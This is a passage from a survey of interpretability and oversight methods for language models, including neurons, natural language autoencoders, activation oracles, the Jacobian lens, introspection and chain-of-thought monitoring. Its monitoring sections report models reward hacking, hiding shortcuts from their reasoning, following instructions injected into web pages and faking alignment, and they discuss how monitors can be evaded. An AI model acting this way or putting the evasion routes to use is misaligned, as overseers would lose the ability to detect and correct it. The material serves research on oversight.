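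Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possible explanation. They found them systematically, even when they applied the field's own criteria for a good explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports the same problem in language models, where repeated searches found circuits that performed a task well but had few parts in common. One circuit had only three connections, none of them indispensable. An engineer who disables a circuit for deception therefore can't assume that the model has lost the ability to deceive.

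Having several explanations is less of a problem when the goal is prediction. If two circuits both correctly predict the model's behavior on new inputs, an overseer may not care which one is "the" mechanism. It becomes a problem if the circuits agree on every tested input but differ on an untested one.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In late 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the case for replacing neurons with learned features, a case he had helped to make. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misdiagnosed superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and the next year they presented it as the first example of superposition. He now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons, so the network was not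 storing a car there.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then varied the network's size over a 300-fold range. Under superposition, a network short of neurons should pack unrelated things together, but the smaller versions used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

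Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. He attributes most of the apparent mixing of unrelated jobs to neurons picking up new, related triggers during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

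*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by his colleagues (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives measurements for a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

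Work from Anthropic's fellowship program supports the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons respond and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, so it looks polysemantic only when its output is ignored. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

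There are good reasons to doubt the larger claim. Cammarata himself says that his percentages depend on how many weak responses one counts and what one regards as a single thing, and that his closer checks used small samples. If "do it yourself" counts as an offshoot of "iy", a determined reader could connect many things. Random text is also an easy comparison for a description such as "mentions of Colorado" to beat. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. And a 2.9% increase in average error is little evidence about rare behavior, which could depend on the weak activations they removed.

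Ameisen and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in 2025. Their transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on every measure they used, including interpretability, even after they discarded the neurons' weaker activations. The newer studies use better tools for describing neurons, so this comparison needs repeating. Readable neurons would not rule out superposition. All the neurons in a language model write into a shared activation that has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, and features could still be crowded together there.

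Knowing what each neuron does is also far from enough to predict what the network will do. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. An overseer who sees the "John" neuron respond can tell that the model is more likely to output a name, but not whether the conversation is about scripture or stolen passwords.

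In their second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in open models. Without any labeled examples, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. Neurons also steered the models' behavior about as well as trained methods did. This makes neurons useful for a first check on a new problem, though a trained probe is still the better choice once someone has collected labeled examples.

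Comparing each neuron before and after further training also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that developers had planted through that training. The comparison can reveal changes that nobody suspected, but it requires the weights of both versions of the model, which the developers of closed frontier models have and outside auditors usually don't.

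## Translating internal activity into words

Researchers who use features, neurons or attribution graphs still have to interpret a list of parts. Newer methods translate an activation directly into words. The most ambitious of them, the natural language autoencoder, writes whole paragraphs. Anthropic published it in May 2026 and uses it when auditing new models.

### From an activation to text and back

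Nobody knows independently what an activation contains, so there is no answer key for training a translator. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by scoring a description on whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. Their procedure uses three copies of one language model:

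1. The target model, which stays fixed, processes some text. The researchers take its activation *h* at one token, from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer *V* receives *h* at a point in its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description *z* of four or five short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor *R*, a copy cut off at the layer *h* came from, reads only *z* and outputs an estimate of *h*.
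4. Training adjusts *V* and *R* to reduce the error.

The loss is

*L* = average of |*h* − *R*(*z*)|², with *z* written by *V* from *h*

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with training making the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely. Researchers report progress as the share of variance explained, which is 1 − *L* / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²), where *h̄* is the average activation. If always predicting *h̄* gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the autoencoder explains 70% of the variance.

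Exact copies of the model do badly at first because a language model has never received one of its own later activations in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a practice stage. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote down what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each, and the researchers trained both copies on these guesses. The copies then explained 30–40% of the variance, which rose to 60–80% with the main training. Nothing in the loss requires readable text, so the main training also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from its initial style. In early runs without the practice stage, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

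The researchers trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested the descriptions on five kinds of question with known answers, such as what a text was about. Scores rose for all three models as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. This autoencoder explained less variance than the other two but did best on four of the five tests. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the results show that the descriptions became more informative but don't show that anyone needed them. Meanwhile, the writing got worse, and the share of false claims about the text hardly changed.

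### Checking one description

The last section described how Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" features active before it began the second line of a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the same first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They took the activation at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The verbalizer's output described comic verse about an animal and gave "He was a hungry rabbit" as a possible continuation. It also included a line about a white jacket, presented as a quotation, that was not in the prompt.

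To test whether the model had really planned to use "rabbit", the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original result from the edited one to get a direction. When they added enough of this direction to the model's activation at the line break, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The change worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

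An edit containing the word "mouse" might push the model toward saying it. The researchers therefore tried a case where the developer's instructions included a line of code rewarding even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, and steering with the difference between the two versions, made odd answers much more common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this shows a causal link, but argue that the added direction may act like a new instruction in the prompt, in which case the result would tell us little about what the model had believed.

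Both experiments rely on the autoencoder's own reconstructor, but a separate check was possible in one case. Researchers had rigged a code tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, which does not involve the verbalizer, supported this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the question, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result.

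### What a good reconstruction shows

A description can be false and still carry enough information about the activation to allow a good reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by deliberately making the practice descriptions false. After the main training, 99.3% of the resulting autoencoder's claims were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an autoencoder given ordinary practice descriptions. Most of the ordinary autoencoder's claims were implausible too, with the share rising from 79% to 92.4% during the main training.

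Training did remove some nonsense. When every practice description ended with a demand to destroy Carthage, the demand disappeared within 100 training steps, because a sentence that never varies cannot help to reconstruct the activation. False statements can still help if they vary with the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text in which Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer offered "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell", which are both wrong but still indicate that the text is giving somebody's full name.

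Lek and colleagues also scored the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. A judge model that saw only the descriptions still picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They slowed this increase by rewarding descriptions for narrowing the range of activations that might fit, rather than for matching a single one.

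It is unclear how much the false specifics contribute to reconstruction. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed specific claims one at a time and detected an effect on reconstruction for only about 2% of them. The test is insensitive, so the true share could be higher. The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that swapping all the names, numbers and quotations at once cut the variance explained by 22 percentage points, three times as much as rewriting the topics. Both results could hold if each detail carries little information but many together carry a lot.

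*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from the descriptions. If the verbalizer swapped "safe" and "dangerous" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstructions would be just as good, but the descriptions would mislead every reader.

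Denamganaï also tested how well a judge model could tell a true account of a conversation from fluent alternatives containing one or two false claims. With the descriptions as evidence, the judge closed 12% of the gap between an uninformed ranking and a perfect one for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript, it closed 92–100%. A harder question was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. The transcript does not reveal this, so it is the kind of case where an overseer would most want a description. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

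The descriptions can still reveal things that a model does not report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. It was nearly always more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this advantage may be smaller for frontier models.

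### Invented detail, private codes and guesses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to separate true claims from invented ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme held up, but only 24% of claims about details did. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim also tended to worsen reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for recurring themes. This works for finding a general topic, such as rabbits, in a model's activity, but is less useful to an investigator who needs to know which file an agent meant to delete.

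Rewarding truth directly is difficult. Bazzani and Mossing had a judge model reward true claims and penalize false ones. This made descriptions more accurate when used in a short final stage of training, but vague when used throughout. The judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so it neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state.

The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which the descriptions carry information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, and the drop did not grow during training. These tests would catch a code that depends on word choice or order, but they could miss one that depends on content, such as using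 "James" for any man's name, because translation would leave the name unchanged.

Dingeto found codes of that kind in small artificial settings where the truth was known exactly. In all five ordinary training runs, reconstruction came to depend on false statements. Most of this dependence disappeared when a separately trained reconstructor read the same text, while dependence on true statements remained. Denamganaï ran a similar swap on two released autoencoders and found signs of a private convention in the one for Gemma but not the one for Qwen.

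Finally, the verbalizer is a full language model, so its descriptions may include guesses. It could correctly identify a medical question from an activation, then add that the model is being cautious because assistants usually are. As a safeguard, the verbalizer receives only one activation and never the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the descriptions with sparse autoencoder features and found strong agreement, although the descriptions were often more specific than the features could confirm. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* relays a worrying result from another post, in which a language model given only the text wrote descriptions that allowed about equally good reconstructions.

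### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation instead of describing it unprompted. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, by giving a copy of each model extra training. The copy receives a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the program adds the activation *v* to the copy's own activation *a* at an early layer, scaled to the same length:

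*a* + |*a*| × *v* / |*v*|

The training questions have known answers. Some concern the developer's instructions to the model, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others ask for the words just before or after the point where the activation came from.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle, which had not been trained on activations from such models, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. However, the oracles tend to answer even when they have little evidence, and the question can lead them to a particular answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles about a model's reply to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names.

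A correct answer can also be less impressive than it looks, because the oracle may work out the surrounding text from the activation and then answer as any reader of that text could. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by training the oracle on questions about what a model would go on to write in its reasoning, chosen so that the text so far did not give away the answer. They also recommend asking repeatedly. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Among cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but this filter excluded four fifths of the cases.

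### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens does not use a second language model at all. It builds on the logit lens, an older technique that takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's final word-scoring step to it, as if the layers in between did not exist. This often gives nonsense in earlier layers, which represent information differently. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, corrects for the difference with an average of gradients:

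*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, this or any later token) / ∂*h*(middle layer, this token)

Averaging over a thousand prompts gives one table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the usual scoring step ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation would, on average, dispose the model to output it, now or later. Suppose increasing an activation's first number by 1 typically raises the score of "rabbit" by 0.8, and increasing its second by 1 lowers that score by 0.2. Ignoring a rescaling step, the activation (2, 1) then gives "rabbit" a score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.4.

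When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the basic lens covers only single-token concepts. It can also miss information that a model uses but is not ready to put into words. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which a model seemed to use one route to process Spanish text and another to report what language it was in. Intervening through the lens disrupted only the reporting.

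Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates* introduced a refinement, the J++ lens. Some tokens contribute very noisy gradients to the average, so it sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate *J* for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. The result is still one linear map per layer. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

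### Choosing between them

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | Two extra copies of the model and long training | Paragraphs, without a question | Anything that does not help to rebuild the activation |
| Activation oracle | One extra copy and questions with known answers | An answer to a question | Anything nobody asks about |
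| Jacobian lens | Gradients from about a thousand prompts | A ranked list of words | How the words relate, and concepts the model is not ready to put into words |

The lens is the least likely of the three methods to produce false content, because it only multiplies and ranks, but readers must work out for themselves what a list such as "reward, bias" means. An autoencoder produces full sentences, which may be wrong. Unlike an oracle, it can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. All three methods need access to the model's activations.

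Compute also limits where an overseer can use autoencoders and oracles. The main training of an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took 16 GPUs a day and a half, or about 580 GPU-hours, while Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B in 90 GPU-hours. An autoencoder also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The transcript of an agent that deletes a backup at step 2,900 will be far longer.

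Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped expose passages where a model had made up a result after its tool failed, because signs of the fabrication appeared throughout the passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at a single token. The best length of text to average over depends on what an investigator is looking for, so someone searching for an unknown problem would have to try several lengths.

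## What a model says about its own reasoning

Anyone who uses a language model can ask it why it did something instead of using the methods in the last section. Suppose the agent that deleted its company's backup had first written in its chain of thought that the disk was nearly full and the backup was the oldest file. When an engineer later asked why it had deleted the backup, the agent said it had wanted to cut storage costs. She then asked whether it had been unsure at the time, and it said yes.

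The agent's note about the full disk may have contributed to the deletion. Its remark about storage costs could not have, because the agent made it after the file was gone. Its claim to have been unsure describes an internal state, and is true only if something in the agent's activations matched that description.

### Reasons given after the answer

A language model's training text is full of people justifying their decisions, so the model can give a convincing reason for an answer whether or not it used that reasoning. A model asked how it added two numbers might describe the carrying method taught in schools simply because people explain addition that way. Lindsey of Anthropic notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) that models can fail to describe accurately how they calculate. Models also did badly when researchers asked them which changes to a case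 would flip their answers, as an earlier section described.

An accurate account is still possible, because a model explaining itself can draw on the activations from its earlier answer. Lindsey tested whether Claude models do this. He inserted the unrelated word "bread" into a model's reply, as if the model had written it, and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When he repeated the test but added the activation pattern for "bread" before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

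The model's account therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on the visible text. But the same experiment led the model to claim as its own an intention that Lindsey had inserted.

### Reports on internal states

A model's report on its own state, like a translated activation, normally can't be checked against a known answer. Lindsey's main experiment made such a check possible by adding a known concept to the model's activations. He recorded a model's activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by one of 50 random words, then subtracted the average activation for other words to get a direction that represented the word's concept. He told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one, then added the direction to its activations, as in the steering experiments described earlier.

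Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when a concept was injected at the layer and strength that worked best. To succeed, it had to report noticing something before it mentioned the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model could otherwise identify the concept from words it had already written. In one trial, the model denied noticing anything, remarked that its mental state felt like its typical "amphitheaters", and only then changed its answer. In another, where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

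Opus 4.1 never claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials with nothing injected. Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, and found no such effect on unrelated questions. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. They think the ability comes largely from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

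Opus 4.1 missed about four in five planted concepts, so an overseer could learn little from a "no". A "yes" is better evidence, but zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If one conversation in a hundred contained the state an overseer was looking for, a model with that false-alarm rate and Opus 4.1's detection rate would give about 15 false alarms for every correct detection.

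Telling the model about the injections also helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. He could verify only whether the model detected a concept and named it correctly. Opus 4.1 often also described what the thought felt like, but it may have made that up.

Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, also did best, so current models may do better. Among the other models, however, capability did not predict scores. Training can also help. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights that learned to report injected concepts, including one it had not seen in training. This kind of training requires the right answer for every example, which researchers have for a concept they planted but not for a goal that a model picked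 up without anyone's knowledge.

### How written reasoning can do real work

A chain of thought differs from these reports because the model may need it to reach the answer. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed number of layers. A layer's computation at one token can influence later tokens only in higher layers, so a result that first appears in the top layer can influence them only if the model writes it down. The written result then enters the bottom layer as part of the next token's input, and the model can continue from there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) therefore describes written reasoning as a form of working memory.

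A hypothetical model has four layers, each of which can double a number and subtract 1. Its task is to do this eight times, starting with 3. After four steps, the top layer holds 33 and no layers are left. If the model writes "33", it can do the other four steps on its next pass and reach 513. The written number is a cause of the answer, since replacing it with 34 would change the answer to 529.

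A model that had learned a shortcut would not need to write out the intermediate steps. In this sequence the distance from 1 doubles at every step, so the answer is (3 − 1) × 256 + 1. A model whose layers could perform these three operations could do the whole calculation in one pass.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to think out loud on tasks it cannot do otherwise and its tendency to do so on tasks it could do silently. They expect that people will usually be able to read the text in both cases, because models learn language from human writing. However, nothing in the architecture prevents a model from using ordinary words with meanings that readers don't share.

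### What the text can leave out

A model has to write down only what it can't carry through the calculation in its activations. Readers can't tell from the "33" in the example that the model was doubling anything. Similarly, the agent with the backup might have written out the dates of several files in its chain of thought because it had to compare them to pick one, while whatever led it to delete a file at all stayed in its activations. Korbak and colleagues accept that even on hard tasks, the visible reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating part is hidden.

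Researchers test for omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with an added hint, such as a remark that a professor favors option C. If the model reliably answers B without the remark and C with it, the remark changed the answer. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did early experiments on unmentioned hints in 2023. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models, trained to reason at length before answering, and found that their chains of thought also often left out hints they had used. Korbak and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that chains of thought are incomplete.

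These results matter most to an overseer who hopes that a model will report what influenced it without being asked. They are weaker evidence about plans that take hundreds of steps, because a model can copy a hinted answer with almost no reasoning and without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues object that such tests don't separate reasoning a model has to write down from reasoning it writes down by habit, and that they typically use simple questions.

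*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) used hints to compare models that reason in text with models that reason in "latent" states, which are lists of numbers passed from one step to the next. Because latent reasoning gives a monitor no text to read, the study tried probes and translations of the latent states instead. A monitor's ability to detect reliance on a hint depended more on the task and on the monitor's access to the model's internals than on the form of reasoning. One property of the task that mattered was whether the correct answer limits the reasoning that can support it. In arithmetic, only certain steps lead to the right total, whereas a skilled writer can argue for several answers to a question about the causes of a war.

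This finding is somewhat reassuring for developers, who can inspect a model's activations. But an outside overseer who has only the model's written reasoning would no longer see any of its reasoning if models switched to latent reasoning.

### Why overseers read it anyway

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, recommend reading chains of thought despite the omissions. Their main argument is that many of the most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer or sabotaging a project over weeks, would require planning too difficult for a transformer to do without writing. If so, at least part of the plan has to appear in text that a monitor can read. The monitor is usually another language model, which flags suspicious passages so that software can block an action or a person can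 look more closely.

Reading a model's chain of thought has also worked in practice. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. One that followed a malicious instruction hidden on a web page wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to." Researchers have used chains of thought to find models that only pretended to share their developers' goals, and to trace a poor test score to broken software rather than the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

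Korbak and colleagues attribute the frankness of reasoning models' chains of thought to how developers train them. Developers reward the final answer and usually leave the chain of thought ungraded, so training shapes that text by whether the text helps the model reach a rewarded answer. A model can learn to keep a plan to cheat out of its answer, where it would lower the reward, and still write the plan in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues trust the reasoning of earlier models less, because those models, which reasoned step by step only when prompted, had learned to make all their text look helpful and harmless.

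It is unclear in how many of these cases the model needed to write out its reasoning and in how many it did so out of habit. A model that wrote "Let's hack" might have been able to hack without writing it. The argument from difficulty also applies only to harms that are difficult to cause. An agent that already has access to a company's servers can delete a backup with one short command, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Korbak and colleagues warn against drawing false confidence from such evidence and present monitoring as an additional layer of safety.

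### How training changes the text

If a developer penalizes a model for writing "Let's hack" in its chain of thought, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the hack or by not mentioning it. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.8 on some task, an undetected shortcut earns 1, and the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A shortcut then earns 0.5 if the reasoning mentions it but still earns 1 if it doesn't, so the model gets the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

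| Behavior | Reward before the penalty | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

Before the penalty is introduced, the model earns no extra reward for leaving a shortcut unmentioned. Afterward, taking the shortcut without mentioning it earns the most reward, so training will favor that behavior if the model ever tries it.

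A developer who counted only the model's admissions would conclude that it had become more honest. Korbak and colleagues warn that grading a model's reasoning directly, even just for style, might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. Its investigation found no clear reduction in how much the reasoning revealed. However, OpenAI says it cannot rule out effects that are harder to measure, and that it would expect enough grading pressure to cause damage. An outside reviewer mostly agreed, writing in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused him.

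Avoiding direct penalties on the reasoning may not be enough to keep it useful for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers could make its reasoning more pleasant too. A penalty for length could remove steps that a monitor needs. If a company publishes chains of thought, users could spot and report problems, but the company might be embarrassed by what they find and start training the text to look safe. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend for or against publishing chains of thought.

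Developers can also train models to reveal more in their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a method that encourages a chain of thought to retain as much information as possible about the output that follows. The method substantially restored what monitors could detect in models whose reasoning had become less informative, in some cases because training had compressed the text or used a monitor to penalize it. In models without this damage, it also improved monitors' predictions of safety-related behavior on three benchmarks.

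This weakens the case for leaving written reasoning entirely alone, which Korbak and colleagues had already said might rule out useful safety methods. However, a chain of thought that contains information about an output may not contain the real reason for it. For example, it could include the agent's plan to delete a backup, which is enough for a monitor to stop it, but give a false motive.

### Models that write less down

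The argument from difficulty is strongest when models can do little without writing out their reasoning, but they are becoming able to do more. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, affects what models can do without a chain of thought. They found that models reason better without one when their perplexity is lower, meaning that they predict unseen text more accurately. Some changes in architecture also improve this reasoning.

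Pretraining is mainly meant to lower perplexity, so this loss of visibility comes with ordinary progress, and a developer cannot avoid it just by leaving the reasoning ungraded. In the invented number task, for example, a weak model might have to write "33" halfway through, while a better one might get to 513 in a single pass.

Wang and colleagues also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains. A model that can control its reasoning on request might also be able to keep things out of it. OpenAI had earlier found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and got worse with more post-training. Wang and colleagues report that controllability can increase with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, and with training on text written by other models. These findings are hard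 to reconcile without knowing which kinds of post-training increase controllability and which reduce it. Wang and colleagues call both their measures imperfect stand-ins for what a monitor would catch, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, already fits that forecast. It writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, according to Mills (2026) in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. OpenAI told Mills that it had not intended this. The company's safety report, quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, found that Astra's chains of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of its predecessors. The UK AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend in its tests of frontier models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,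 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

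## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

The Finnish ombudsman could compare any reason the lender gave for its refusal with the lender's scoring rules. People use explanation methods on neural networks because they have no correct account of how the network reached its output, so they have nothing to compare the explanation with. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by changing the input, the training data or the model itself and seeing whether the result fits the explanation.

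### Deleting the highest-ranked inputs

Suppose a classifier gives the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a score of 0.90 for being positive, and an attribution method ranks "superb" as the most important word. Deleting "superb" lowers the score to 0.40, while deleting a randomly chosen word, the second "the", lowers it only to 0.85. The output depends much more on "superb" than on that "the", so the method did better than a random pick. The test doesn't show that "superb" matters more than every other word, or that the method scored the other words correctly.

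Deleting "superb" also leaves the sentence unfinished. A classifier trained on finished reviews has probably seen few sentences like that, so part of the fall may come from the incomplete sentence rather than the missing praise. The random deletion doesn't control for this, because "The plot is thin but acting is superb" still reads normally.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two common versions of the test. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when the top-ranked inputs are removed, and it should be high. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only those inputs are kept, and it should be low. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. For example, a hypothetical classifier starts at 0.5, adds 0.3 if a review contains "superb",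 "brilliant" or both, and adds 0.1 for "enjoyable". A review with all three words scores 0.9.

| Word named by the explanation | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only that word | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "enjoyable" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Enjoyable" scores better as an explanation on comprehensiveness, because "brilliant" makes up for the loss when "superb" is removed. "Superb" scores better on sufficiency. A developer can therefore make either explanation look more faithful by reporting only the measure on which it scores better.

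With images, the tester also has to decide what to put in place of the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on one image classifier, using replacements such as black, the average color and random noise. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. They proved that this happens even when the model is a weighted sum. In the model 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 5, setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting *x*₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so by that test a good explanation should rank *x*₂ first. But adding the same amount of noise to each input changes the output twice as much for *x*₁ as for *x*₂, so by that test *x*₁ should come first.

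None of the usual replacements both removed the information and left an image like those in the training data. The classifier often still predicted an object with confidence when shown only the replacement. Picard and colleagues designed a replacement for each model, an image that produces no activation in the model's second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data, but did not eliminate it.

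### Retraining without them

A researcher can test an explanation by deleting the inputs it ranks highest from every example, training a new model on what is left, and measuring how far accuracy falls. Picard and colleagues cite Hooker and colleagues, who argued for retraining because a model that was not trained on the altered inputs could lose accuracy either because they are unfamiliar or because information has been removed.

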